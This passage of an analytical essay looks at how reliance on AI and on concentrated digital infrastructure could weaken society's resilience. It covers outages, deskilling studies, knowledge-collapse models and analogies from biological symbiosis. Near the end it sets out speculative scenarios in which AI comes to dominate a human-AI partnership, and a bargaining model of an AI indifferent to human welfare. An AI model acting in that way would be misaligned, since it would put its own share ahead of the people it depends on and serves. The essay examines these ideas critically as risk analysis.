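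Unlike with an outage, no company can fix a flaw of this kind centrally, because the algorithm is a published method used in countless products, and each has to switch to a different one. The flaw may also be harder to notice. A bank's customers notice within minutes when its website is down, but an attacker who can forge a signature or read a message may go undetected. A backup that uses the same algorithm offers no protection. The newer standards offer an alternative, and in this case the people who found the weaknesses told the US government before they told the public.

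### Why concentration may still be worth it

A large provider can afford better engineers, more spare equipment and round-the-clock monitoring, so it may fail much less often than the systems it replaces. If 100 hospitals each run their own system, and each system is down 1% of the time, then on average one hospital's system is down at any given time, and that hospital can send patients to its neighbours. If all 100 move to one provider that is down 0.2% of the time, each hospital's downtime falls from about 88 hours a year to about 18, but during those 18 hours no hospital has a working system.

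The shared provider is the better choice unless an hour without the system does more than five times as much harm per hospital when every hospital loses it together as when one loses it alone. The harm probably doesn't rise that much for routine appointment booking, but it easily could for emergency care, because patients would have nowhere else to go. A provider that is dangerous for emergency care can still look excellent in the statistics, because average downtime doesn't show whether failures coincide.

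Concentration can also speed up repairs. L3Harris stabilised the air traffic network by blocking messages from two sites, and Scribner (2026), in *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*, reports that the FAA then disabled the relevant function on about 60 similar routers. If those routers had belonged to 60 separate owners, some owners would have taken months to do the same. This advantage has limits. CrowdStrike corrected its update within 78 minutes, but the correction couldn't reach computers that were unable to start.

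Another reply is that people coped. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the ground stop began, and they landed safely. During the CrowdStrike outage some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand. Daily Baltic's *Digital dependence can disrupt society without AI or hackers* (2026) summarises a more pessimistic view from the Estonian commentator Kristjan Port, who points out that people, not the router, stopped the flights because they could no longer trust their radar and radios. He thinks owners are losing the ability to keep their systems running when something goes wrong.

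Stopping the flights was surely right because it kept passengers safe, but it worked because aircraft can wait on the ground. A city can't go without drinking water while engineers investigate a fault, so the aviation record is only mildly reassuring about vital functions that can't be stopped safely.

### From short outages to a global catastrophe

Outages reveal dependencies that nobody had written down. Few British bank customers probably knew that they relied on a database in Virginia. Outages also show the minimum extent to which one fault can spread, since whatever stopped once could stop again.

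We can't tell from these outages what would happen if the same services stayed down for months. Hospitals can postpone operations for a day, shops can sell what is on the shelves and generators can run on stored fuel. Once those reserves ran out, the harm would grow much faster than the length of the outage. Most of these outages also came from software faults that left the equipment intact. When a fire destroyed servers at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025, officials needed weeks to restore many of the services, and staff permanently lost a large store of work files that had no backup.

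The repairers also had outside help. Amazon's engineers had electricity, telephones and food while they worked, and CrowdStrike's customers could hire technicians and buy new computers. A large solar storm or a nuclear war could knock out the service and the help needed to restore it at the same time. An independent repair crew is a kind of backup, and its value depends on beta just as the value of a second set of lines does.

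A record without disasters also proves little. No failure has disabled all the large cloud providers at once in the roughly 20 years since the industry began. If the chance of such a failure were the same every year, 20 years without one would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with an annual chance as high as 14%. The true figure is probably far lower, but the reason to think so is that the providers run separate equipment in many countries, which has little to do with their record so far.

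The evidence on AI in particular is even more limited. Apart from Waymo's taxis, these cases mostly involve ordinary software. Staff in many of the affected organisations had done the work without it before, or at least had paper forms and a procedure to follow, and they had to manage without it for only a few hours or days.

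## How delegation erodes the skill to manage without AI

Staff can go back to an old way of working only while they still know how. In the formula for whether a vital function survives, *r* is the chance that people can do the job unaided once the AI has failed. Few studies have measured how regular use of AI affects this ability. Most cover only weeks or months, and their results conflict.

### Doctors who had used AI

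In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious growths on the screen. They did so as part of a trial, using the system on some dates and switching it off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) compared the examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before, and in 22.4% of 648 afterwards. All 19 doctors had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

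The AI may not have caused all of this. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long each examination took. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors' skills had declined too much for the AI to make up for it, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload.

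A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's change from the first period to the last was statistically significant.

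The Norwegian design is closer to what would happen in a catastrophe, because the AI was removed and not restored, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade after doctors stop using AI. But their own result offers limited reassurance, because the experienced doctors did no better with AI than without it and so may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors were still improving with practice, which could have hidden a loss. The data are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23% among the experienced doctors, nearly as large as the Polish decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite another study, by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI held up over three years, but practice could have hidden a loss there too.

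Taken at face value, the Polish result is a relative decline of about a fifth. Even if people's chance of running a vital function without AI fell by the same proportion, from 95% to 75%, integration would still help in any catastrophe that the AI had more than an 80% chance of surviving.

### Students and pilots

A skill can also disappear because newcomers never learn it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. After each of four sessions, the students took an exam without any help.

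The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower in the exam than students who had only had books (about 27% of the marks instead of 32%). The tutoring version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores about the same. The ordinary chatbot gave the right answer only about half the time, but Bastani and colleagues found that the harm came mainly from students using it as a "crutch", often just asking for the answer. The students also didn't think they had learned less, which is a bad sign for a society that relies on people to notice when they need more practice.

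This experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the Polish study because access to the chatbot was assigned at random. But each exam came straight after the practice session, so the results don't show how much the students would have known a year later. They also come from only one school and a 2023 AI model. Hürriyet Daily News' *OECD warns AI boosts grades but not lasting learning* describes a 2026 report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, that gives a similar warning. The report uses this experiment as one of its examples, so the two shouldn't count as separate evidence.

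Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, who had nearly 18,000 hours of flying experience on average, in a simulator with various automatic systems turned off. The pilots could still read the instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, even though only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the system that shows pilots how to steer turned off.

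The pilots had more trouble with the thinking. Without the computer that normally handles navigation, they had to keep track of where they were and decide what to do next. All 16 had learned to do this with older radio equipment, but none still practised it. They missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. They also had trouble recognising failed instruments when the usual warnings were off. A 1971 study found a similar pattern in people who stopped flying for four months.

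Casner and colleagues tested so few pilots, with no earlier test of the same people, that they couldn't show automation had caused these problems. Pilots thought about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, compared with 7% when they flew without automatic guidance. Those whose minds wandered more while using automation did worse on the thinking tasks. A person who actively checks what the AI is doing may therefore keep more of the skill than one who just waits for an alarm.

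The difference between manual skill and judgment matters for vital services because AI mostly takes over judgment. After a cyberattack, a water-plant operator might still be able to turn any valve but not know which one to turn. The pilots in this study had learned to fly without modern automation, but people who have worked with AI from the start, like the Turkish students, may have no older skill to fall back on.

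### A model of skill and delegation

None of these studies shows what happens over decades. The engineers Jeongju Park, Musu Kim and Sekyung Han tried to work that out with a mathematical model in *The enrichment paradox*. They took part of their inspiration from bacteria that lose genes after moving into a host that does the same work for them. In the model, *H* is people's unaided ability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), *D* is the share of their work that they delegate to AI, and *K* is the AI's ability on the same scale as *H*. People's ability changes at the rate

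d*H*/d*t* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

The part before the minus sign is learning, and *α* sets its speed. People learn only from the share of the work they still do themselves, 1 − *D*. They learn faster if they already know something, and more slowly as they approach full ability. Because of the small number *ε*, usually 0.01, they can start again from nothing, for instance with a textbook. The part after the minus sign is forgetting, and *β* sets its speed. People forget faster when they delegate more.

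Suppose people have 80% of full ability, and that *α* is 0.05 and *β* is 0.03, the values in most of the simulations. If they delegate a tenth of their work, they gain 0.0073 in ability and lose 0.0024 at each step, so they improve. If they delegate half, they gain 0.0041 and lose 0.012, so they get worse.

A second equation describes how much they delegate:

d*D*/d*t* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

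People delegate more when the AI is better at the work than they are, and when *D̄*, the average level of delegation across the population, is higher. *γ* and *δ* set the strength of these two influences. In this model, delegation makes people worse at the work, which widens the gap between them and the AI and gives them more reason to delegate.

The equations have two stable states, one where people keep full ability and delegate nothing, and one where they have no ability and delegate everything. Any society in between eventually drifts towards one of them, depending on where it starts. The first state is stable only while the AI is less able than a fully skilled person (*K* below 1), whereas the second is always stable.

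Park and colleagues then simulated 100 people whose ability and delegation also varied at random. Everyone began with about 80% of full ability and delegated about a tenth of their work. On average, people ended with more than 80% of full ability when *K* was below 0.8, 59% when it was 0.85, 16% at 0.9 and less than 5% at 0.95. Final ability fell most steeply around *K* = 0.85, which they call the critical threshold. They estimated *K* by comparing AI and human scores on four professional tests, and got 0.86 for GPT-4 in 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in 2025. If the model is right, society has already passed the threshold, at least for work that resembles those tests.

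In the simulations, an unreliable AI was better for people's skills. With *K* at 0.9 and an AI that never failed, average ability ended at 0.127. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, ability ended at 0.346, or 2.7 times as high, because people had to practise. Compulsory practice had a similar effect. Doing 20% of the work without AI raised ability from 0.159 to 0.305. (The starting figure is higher here because the AI in these runs already failed 5% of the time.)

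These improvements are smaller than they sound. With 20% practice, people keep 0.305 of their full ability, which is less than a third, although the paper's introduction describes this as preserving most of it. Suppose we treat *H* loosely as *r*. With *r*₀ at 0.95 and *a* at 0.9, the break-even is 0.5, and reaching it in the model takes about 40% practice. With *r*₀ at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the break-even is only 0.2, and 10% practice is enough. The simulations also leave out the harm from AI failures. If a hospital's AI failed one day in four, the staff would stay in practice, but patients might die because of the failures.

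### How well the evidence supports the model

The main weakness, which Park and colleagues acknowledge, is that existing data support the rates at which people lose skills but not the threshold or the two stable states. They describe the threshold as a hypothesis until long-term studies test it. Even the support for the rates is modest. They fitted *β* separately to results for students, endoscopists, pilots and people who navigate by GPS, and each fit was bound to succeed because it had one unknown and one data point.

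Some of those data points don't measure forgetting. The Turkish students failed to learn something new rather than losing a skill they had. For pilots, the model treats a 38% failure rate on certain tasks as a 38% loss of ability, and for GPS it treats a correlation as a 30% decline. The endoscopy figure comes from the Polish clinics. The experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate fell by only 4% in relative terms, and using that figure instead would give a much lower rate of forgetting or none.

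In the model's equations, the fully skilled state remains stable until *K* reaches 1. The lower threshold of 0.85 comes from the simulation, where random variation can push people towards dependence earlier, and it ranges from about 0.82 to 0.92 under different assumptions. Since the model has two stable states, the outcome also depends on how skilled people are at the start and how much they already delegate.

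The most ambitious test uses math scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. Between 2003 and 2022, the average score in OECD countries fell from 500 to 472. Park and colleagues fitted their learning equation to 102 scores from 15 countries, using the share of people online as a measure of delegation. The equation accounts for 94.6% of the variation with three parameters, while the rival models needed 16 or 30.

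This is much weaker evidence than it seems. The equation also needs a starting score for each country, and a model that starts Finland and Indonesia at their own levels will get most of the variation right before it predicts any change. Counting the 15 starting scores as parameters would add about 69 points to the model's penalty on the statistical measure that Park and colleagues use to compare models, which is more than its 20-point lead. Internet access is also a poor measure of delegation, since people use the internet for many things besides avoiding mathematics. Changes in curricula and populations, and school closures during COVID-19, could also have affected scores. Park and colleagues point out that scores had already fallen to 489 by 2018, before the pandemic, and that they fell more in countries with more internet use, but accept that this doesn't establish the cause.

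The equation for delegation assumes that people hand over work whenever AI is better at it. But people still play chess against each other because they enjoy it, even though programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. The assumption is more realistic for a utility whose main goal is reliable power at low cost, and less realistic where professional rules or pride keep people doing the work themselves.

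Average ability can also be misleading, because an average of 0.3 could mean that every operator remembers 30% of the job or that 30% of them remember all of it. In the second case, the skilled operators could keep the most important plants running and teach the others. Keeping a vital function going may depend less on how much the average worker has forgotten than on whether enough experts remain and can get to where they are needed.

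### How long relearning takes

Park and colleagues make their most alarming claim about recovery. They say that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to regain the skill. One can check this with their own learning equation. If the AI is gone, people delegate nothing, so the forgetting term disappears. The time they need to get from no ability to half of full ability is then

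*t* = ln((1 + 2*ε*)/*ε*) / (*α*(1 + *ε*))

With *ε* at 0.01, the formula gives a recovery time of about 4.6/*α*, or about 92 steps at the simulations' *α* of 0.05. The paper's estimate for the same values is 1/(*αε*), or about 2,000 steps. That estimate reflects how slowly people learn at the very beginning, but in the model they learn faster as they improve. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 78 steps, much closer to the formula's 92.

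The size of *ε* also matters much less than the claim implies. If *ε* is a hundred times smaller, recovery takes only twice as long. Recovery is impossible only if *ε* is exactly zero, because then people have nothing to start from.

The result depends far more on *α*, and the paper uses three very different values:

| Where the value appears | *α* | Time to regain half of full ability |
|---|---|---|
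| Fits to the studies of students, doctors, pilots and GPS users | 1 | 4.6 sessions, weeks or months |
| Simulations | 0.05 | 92 steps |
| Fit to PISA scores | 0.013 (range 0.008 to 0.038) | 350 years (range 120 to 570) |

Only the last row, which assumes that time in the fit is measured in years, gives a value in centuries. That value can't describe how fast people learn, because every child starts with almost no mathematics and learns a good deal of it in ten years of school. The fit probably reflects how slowly a country's average score changes instead.

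The same values also contradict the other half of the claim, that delegation erodes skill rapidly. In the PISA fit, *β* is 0.004, so complete delegation for a decade would destroy only about 4% of a skill. With the endoscopy values, doctors would lose nearly all of their skill within a decade, but would then regain half of it in about five weeks. None of the paper's fits gives both a rapid loss and a recovery that takes centuries.

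Real cases suggest that relearning usually takes months or years. In the 2000s the United States needed more of a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, but no longer knew how to make it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that officials had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the experts had retired or left. Engineers needed several years and tens of millions of dollars to make the material again. Survivors of a global catastrophe could not count on the electricity, laboratories and rich government that those engineers had.

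Losing a skill can be deadly even if people can relearn it. A city without water can't wait even the five weeks in the most optimistic row of the table. If a few people still know how to run the pumps by hand, they may restart them within days, but if everyone has to learn from a manual, many residents could die before the water is back.

### Knowledge that people stop sharing

Relearning a skill is easier if somebody has written down how to do it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar argue in a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that AI could weaken this shared store of knowledge, a result they call "knowledge collapse". *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) explains the argument with a simplified version of their model and assesses the evidence for it.

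A doctor who works out a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and also learns something that may later reach colleagues, students and textbooks. The doctor makes the effort alone but shares the wider benefit with everyone else, so even without AI, people put in less effort than would be best for society. An AI system that supplies the diagnosis helps the patient just as much, but in the model it adds nothing to general knowledge. The AI also relies on that knowledge, so its advice gets worse as the knowledge shrinks.

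In the simplified version, let *G* be the store of general knowledge, *e* the effort that people make, *λ* the amount that effort adds, and *d* the share of the store that becomes outdated or forgotten each year. Then

next year's *G* = (1 − *d*)*G* + *λe*

The store of knowledge, *G*, stays constant when *G* = *λe*/*d*. Suppose *d* is 0.05, *λ* is 0.04 and effort, *e*, is 1. *G* then settles at 0.8. If AI leads people to halve their effort, *G* falls towards 0.4, but after ten years it is still 0.64. A society could therefore benefit from better answers for a long time before it noticed that it was adding too little knowledge to replace what it was losing.

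When general knowledge is scarce, people get less out of their own effort, so they may try even less. This steady decline becomes a collapse only if they cut back sharply enough, in which case a society with plenty of knowledge can end up with very little. More accurate AI could then make people worse off beyond a certain point. Kallel and El Louadi stress that this result is conditional, and that popular accounts wrongly turned it into a proof that AI will destroy human knowledge. The result depends on how much effort people withdraw as AI improves, which the original paper doesn't estimate. Professional duty, curiosity or a legal requirement could keep people working on hard problems.

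The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. Programmers may have kept sharing what they learned where researchers can't see it, such as in company documents. That shift would still matter after a catastrophe, because people couldn't use private documents to rebuild if they had no access to them.

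In an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, people who had written essays with an AI chatbot did worse than others when they later wrote without it. Kallel and El Louadi consider this weak evidence because the study was small, short and limited to essays. They also cite studies in which AI made office workers faster. General knowledge could grow if those workers spend the time they save on harder problems and share what they find.

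The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge also looks too strong. AI helped to find flaws in PHP, and both the flaws and their fixes are now public knowledge. For resilience, though, it matters where the knowledge ends up and whether anyone can use it without AI. If the data centres stopped running, engineers could still use a published explanation that they can follow, but not a method that exists only inside an AI model.

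People who see these dangers may still have little reason to act. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) uses game theory to show how choices that make sense for each person can leave everyone worse off. Suppose each of 100 utilities could keep its operators in practice for $1 million a year, and each that did so would prevent an expected $3 million a year in harm to the country, of which the utility itself would bear $200,000. No utility gains by paying, although the country would be $200 million a year better off if they all did. Once most utilities stop paying, training courses close and the others find it harder to continue. Hila calls this kind of trap lock-in and argues that communication and shared rules can prevent it. The argument is theoretical, but it doesn't depend on anyone being lazy or mistaken about AI.

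### Skills that societies can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without disaster. Few people in cities can now shoe a horse, make soap or do long division quickly, and they have used the time to learn other things. On this view, a doctor who no longer needs to search for polyps can spend more time talking to patients, which makes society richer and perhaps more resilient.

Park and colleagues tested this reply by adding a second skill to their model. When AI could do only one of the two jobs, people who put all their spare time into the other had slightly more ability overall than they had without AI. When AI could do both, people lost both skills. The benefit therefore lasts only as long as there is something worth learning that AI can't do well. The model's weaknesses also apply to this result, including the assumption that people stop doing whatever AI does better.

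Total ability is also the wrong measure here. If operators at a water company become excellent planners but forget how to run the pumps by hand, their total ability may rise even though they are less likely to be able to restore the water during a cyberattack.

Societies have replaced old skills with better ones before and adapted when a replacement failed, which is somewhat reassuring. But many of those replacements fail one at a time. When a calculator breaks, millions of others still work, and many of those run on a small battery or solar cell. AI services that share a few models, cloud providers and chip suppliers are much more likely to fail at the same time. No modern society has yet had to manage through a worldwide loss of electricity or digital systems, so nobody knows which lost skills it would need.

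Some organisations have resumed teaching a skill they had dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching its students to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellites had made the skill seem unnecessary. It brought the lessons back in 2015, partly because it feared an enemy could disrupt GPS. The students needed only a few hours of teaching, and some people could still teach them.

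## What symbiosis in nature suggests about dependence

The Naval Academy could bring back navigation by the stars because books and teachers had survived, but some organisms that relied on a partner for a function have permanently lost the ability to perform it themselves. Several writers on AI borrow examples of these close partnerships, called symbioses, from biology. The analogy can point to a mechanism that people might otherwise miss, provided they also check where the two cases differ, but it can't show that AI will have the same effects.

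### Aphids and *Buchnera*

Aphids live on plant sap, which contains too little of some amino acids they need to build proteins. A bacterium called *Buchnera*, which lives inside their cells, makes these amino acids for them. Mothers have passed it to their young for over 100 million years. Life inside the aphid made many of the bacterium's genes unnecessary, and its chromosome is now only about 11% as large as that of *E. coli*, a free-living relative, according to *Repeated horizontal acquisition of lagriamide-producing symbionts in Lagriinae beetles*. This shrinkage inspired the model of skill loss in *The enrichment paradox*. The aphid and *Buchnera* now depend on each other completely, a relationship called obligate dependence.

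Depending on *Buchnera* also exposes the aphid to the bacterium's weaknesses. In *Aphid Thermal Tolerance Is Governed by a Point Mutation in Bacterial Symbionts*, Dunbar, Wilson and colleagues (2007) studied a mutation that removes one letter of *Buchnera*'s DNA and nearly eliminates one of its defences against heat. They kept two-day-old aphids at about 35°C for four hours, roughly what an aphid might experience after falling onto hot ground. Aphids whose bacteria had the mutation later produced few or no young and had less than 0.1% of the usual number of bacteria. Aphids with ordinary *Buchnera* kept about 30% of their bacteria, and almost all reproduced.

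But at a constant 15 or 20°C, aphids with the mutation reproduced faster than those without it. In laboratory colonies that researchers kept cool, the mutation took over twice. It also occurred in wild aphids from Wisconsin and New York, but not in samples from Arizona and Utah.

A utility that can't run without its AI is in the aphid's position, because anything that disables the AI also disables the utility. The mutation's success in cool colonies also suggests that if utilities choose AI systems by their cost and performance on ordinary days, they may favour the ones that do worst in a crisis.

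*Extended genomes* describes inherited symbiosis as a possible "evolutionary rabbit hole" that is easier to enter than to leave. In one aphid species, the bacterium *Buchnera* can no longer make two of the nutrients its host needs. *Serratia symbiotica from the Aphid Cinara cedri* (Lamelas, Gosalbes and colleagues, 2011) reports that a second bacterium now shares the work of making one of them, so the aphid has coped with a failing partner by depending on another as well. Aphids rarely replace *Buchnera* completely, and *Unity Makes Strength* counts only two documented cases.

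The comparison is weaker on whether people could reverse their dependence on AI. *Buchnera* can't recover lost genes because it lives sealed inside aphids and doesn't exchange DNA with other bacteria. People can relearn a lost skill from books, from foreigners or by experiment, and a company can change its software supplier within months or years. Society would be in *Buchnera*'s position only if it lost the teachers and the records along with the skill.

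### Corals and their algae

Reef-building corals get most of their energy from algae that live in their tissue. If the sea stays about 1°C above its usual summer maximum for several weeks, the algae start to produce harmful chemicals and the coral loses its algae. Biologists call this bleaching because the coral turns white. A bleached coral is still alive and can take in algae again if the water cools soon enough, but otherwise it may starve. Between January 2023 and the spring of 2025, heat was high enough to cause bleaching across about 84% of the world's reef area.

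Some corals can get by without their usual algae. In 2006 Andréa Grottoli and colleagues reported that one Hawaiian species, after bleaching, caught enough plankton to meet all its energy needs, while two other species did not increase their feeding. Some corals can also take in a more heat-tolerant type of alga, which lets them survive another 1 to 1.5°C of warming. As with the aphids, the partner that helps most in a heatwave is less helpful in normal years, when corals with the heat-tolerant alga tend to grow more slowly.

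In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) mentions corals and algae as an example of an unequal partnership, and considers making AI's spread depend on people. Coral bleaching, in which stressed corals lose their algae, shows that such dependence doesn't protect against a shock that disables one partner. A solar storm, for example, could disable AI that people rely on, even if that AI also depended on people.

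A bleached coral can take in new algae from the surrounding water, but a society that lost AI would have to repair its power stations, cables and data centres before AI could return. It might have to manage without AI for years, much longer than the few months a coral has to survive without algae.

### Mitochondria and the question of who benefits

Mitochondria, which supply most of the energy in human cells, descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Most of their genes have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. Human mitochondria have only 37 genes left, and the nucleus holds the instructions for more than 1,000 of the proteins they use.

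Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026) argue in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts* that partners who can't live apart aren't necessarily both better off together. Once each partner has given up an essential function to the other, separation kills both, even if one or both did just as well before they met.

In the model, competition among bacteria inside a host favours those that take more from it, while competition among hosts favours those with helpful bacteria. Bacteria usually evolve to exploit their hosts if each host contains many bacteria, if there are few hosts, or if bacteria can move between hosts. Hosts also evolve to take more from their bacteria, but often end up no better off. Cooperation is more likely when bacteria pass only from parent to offspring, because they then do well only if their host does, but it still fails if the host population is too small.

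AI models move between organisations very easily, and in Lynch and colleagues' theory, easy movement is the condition that favours exploitation. A model could spread to thousands of companies because it is cheap and pleasant to use, even if it left each of them less able to cope with a disaster. The comparison is loose because the theory is about genes, and because customers can test a product before they buy it. Many biologists also dispute Lynch and colleagues' view of mitochondria, because they think the energy from mitochondria made complex life possible.

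Their general point still applies to AI. Even a hospital that stops working whenever its AI fails may be better off than if it had never adopted AI.

### Response diversity

Partners in a symbiosis do different jobs. Among species that do the same job, response diversity (differences in how they react to the same disturbance) is what matters. The American corn crop lacked this diversity in 1970.

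Jamaica's reefs show the danger of depending on one species for a vital job. Fish and sea urchins both used to eat the seaweed that would otherwise smother the corals. Fishing removed most of the fish, but the urchins kept the seaweed down. Then in 1983 a disease killed nearly all the urchins. In 1994 the ecologist Terry Hughes reported that coral cover had fallen from more than half of the reefs in the late 1970s to less than 5%. Hurricanes had done some of the damage, but corals normally recover from hurricanes if something keeps eating the seaweed. A survey in 1982 might have missed the danger, because it would have shown how much seaweed the urchins ate but not how much the reefs depended on them alone.

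Response diversity can also make a food supply steadier. The salmon of Bristol Bay in Alaska belong to several hundred local populations, which have good and bad years at different times. Daniel Schindler and colleagues estimated in 2010 that if the salmon were a single population, the yearly catch would vary 2.2 times as much and the fishery would have to close ten times as often.

The best ecological argument for integration is that people and computers are vulnerable to different shocks. A water company whose plant can be run by either people or computers therefore has more response diversity than one that relies on people alone. But it loses this advantage if the plant needs both at once, and every company loses some of it if they all use the same AI model.

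The fish and the urchins also differ from most human fallbacks because both fed on the reef every day. If a company keeps people only as a backup for running a plant, they may get worse at the job while they wait. The company would then have only one working way to run the plant, even though its plans listed two.

### The adaptive cycle

Holling, whose work on the budworm forest introduced the distinction between two kinds of resilience, later proposed that ecosystems and societies tend to pass through a four-phase cycle, which he and the ecologist Lance Gunderson set out in *Panarchy* (2002). In the first phase, growth, many species or firms have room to try different things. In the second, a few successful ones take over, connections tighten, and the system becomes efficient but rigid. A shock then causes a collapse, which releases the resources the old system had tied up. In the last phase,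 renewal, survivors and newcomers put these resources to new uses. In a forest, young trees grow, mature fir fills the land, the budworm kills it, and seedlings compete for the light.

AI adoption could follow the same cycle. Companies might first try many AI tools while their staff can still work without them. Later they might settle on a few suppliers, remove spare capacity and let old skills fade, until a fault causes many of their systems to fail at once. The cycle adds the idea that long success can itself cause rigidity. It also draws attention to what survives the collapse, such as seeds in the soil or, for people, manuals and retired engineers.

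The main criticism is that the idea is hard to test. It doesn't specify how long each phase lasts, and its proponents accept that systems can skip phases or go through them in a different order. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how rigid a society is, so one can say that any society that collapsed was in the rigid phase and any that survived was still growing. Gunderson and Holling themselves treated the cycle largely as a metaphor for organising ideas.

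Parts of the adaptive cycle are testable. The study of Pueblo societies found a loss of resilience before four of five transformations, which supports the claim that systems become fragile before they change. It doesn't show that success made them fragile, or that renewal follows. The Hohokam canals suggest that renewal may not follow, at least for the people who depended on the old system. The adaptive cycle is therefore a reason to look for growing rigidity in systems that use AI, but it can't predict when or whether they will fail.

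### Could people and AI become one individual?

The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey takes the comparison with mitochondria further in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023). He argues that people and AI could become a single evolutionary individual, as two microbes did when they formed the complex cell.

Natural selection can act on a pair as a unit if pairs differ from each other, produce new pairs, and pass on the features that affect their success. People already have children who resemble them, but AI devices don't reproduce. Rainey's solution is a rule that every child receives a device with a copy of the contents of a parent's device. Pairs that worked well together would then leave more pairs like themselves, and over many generations selection could make each partner more dependent on the other. Eventually the partnership might no longer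 need the rule.

An experiment with bacteria shows how selection from outside can keep two types together. Rainey's colleagues mixed red and green bacteria in equal numbers to make 60 small communities that looked yellow. The green bacteria grew faster. Every two days the researchers kept the 30 communities closest to yellow and used each to start two new ones. Yellow communities remained after 35 rounds. When the researchers chose the 30 at random instead, green took over every time.

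One objection is that people have always depended on tools, and nobody thinks a carpenter and a hammer form a new organism. Rainey accepts much of the comparison but replies that AI can learn from its user and respond at once, so the two can adapt to each other much faster.

Rainey also calls such a transition "imminently realizable", which is hard to accept if it depends on natural selection. Suppose 1% of families have an AI partnership that leads to 10% more surviving children, and they always pass it on. It would take about 48 generations, or well over 1,000 years, for half of all families to have it. Inheritance is also weak today, since a child's phone mostly runs software installed by its manufacturer and a few software companies. Ordinary delegation could make people dependent on AI within a few decades, long before natural selection had much effect.

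In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey acknowledges that today's large AI models don't reproduce. Developers retrain and update them, so the models change the conditions in which people live without forming family lines. Rainey suggests that companies might make the transition sooner. If a company's routines and knowledge were stored in an AI system, someone could copy the system and recruit new staff to create a similar company. Selection could act on these combinations of staff and AI much faster than on families because creating a new company doesn't take the 25 years of a human generation.

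People would not necessarily be in charge of such an individual. In the complex cell, one partner gave rise to the nucleus and the other became the mitochondrion, which does essential work under the nucleus's control. Rainey warns that people could end up in the mitochondrion's role even though they built the AI. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, adds that an evolutionary individual would not automatically have a single mind.

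Dependence matters for resilience because whatever destroys one partner also endangers the other. Heat can threaten an aphid by killing the bacteria it depends on. Similarly, if people could no longer raise children or run companies without AI, a catastrophe that destroyed the AI would threaten them too.

### A model of trade between people and AI

A more hopeful view is that mutual need will keep the relationship good for both sides. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), the philosopher Aydin Mohseni tests this by using a model from bargaining theory to ask when an AI that doesn't care about people would still leave them at least as well off as they were before AI.

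People and AI divide one unit of resources. People get a share *x* and the AI gets the rest. People's welfare is

1 − e^(−*sx*)

where *s* is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, people had everything (*x* = 1) and *s* was 1, so their welfare was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI raises *s*. To get back to 0.63, people need *sx* = 1, so the share that restores their old welfare is 1/*s*.

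The AI's independence, *θ*, is the fraction of its output per unit of resources that it could still produce without people's help. At 0 it can do nothing without them, and at 1 it doesn't need them at all. To get their help, it must leave them at least the share that sustains human labour, institutions and infrastructure. With their help, the AI's output is proportional to 1 − *x*. If it had all the resources and no help, its output would be proportional to *θ*. It therefore gains from the arrangement only if *x* is less than 1 − *θ*. Both sides can come out ahead only if

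*θ* < 1 − (the larger of the share that sustains human labour and the share that restores people's old welfare)

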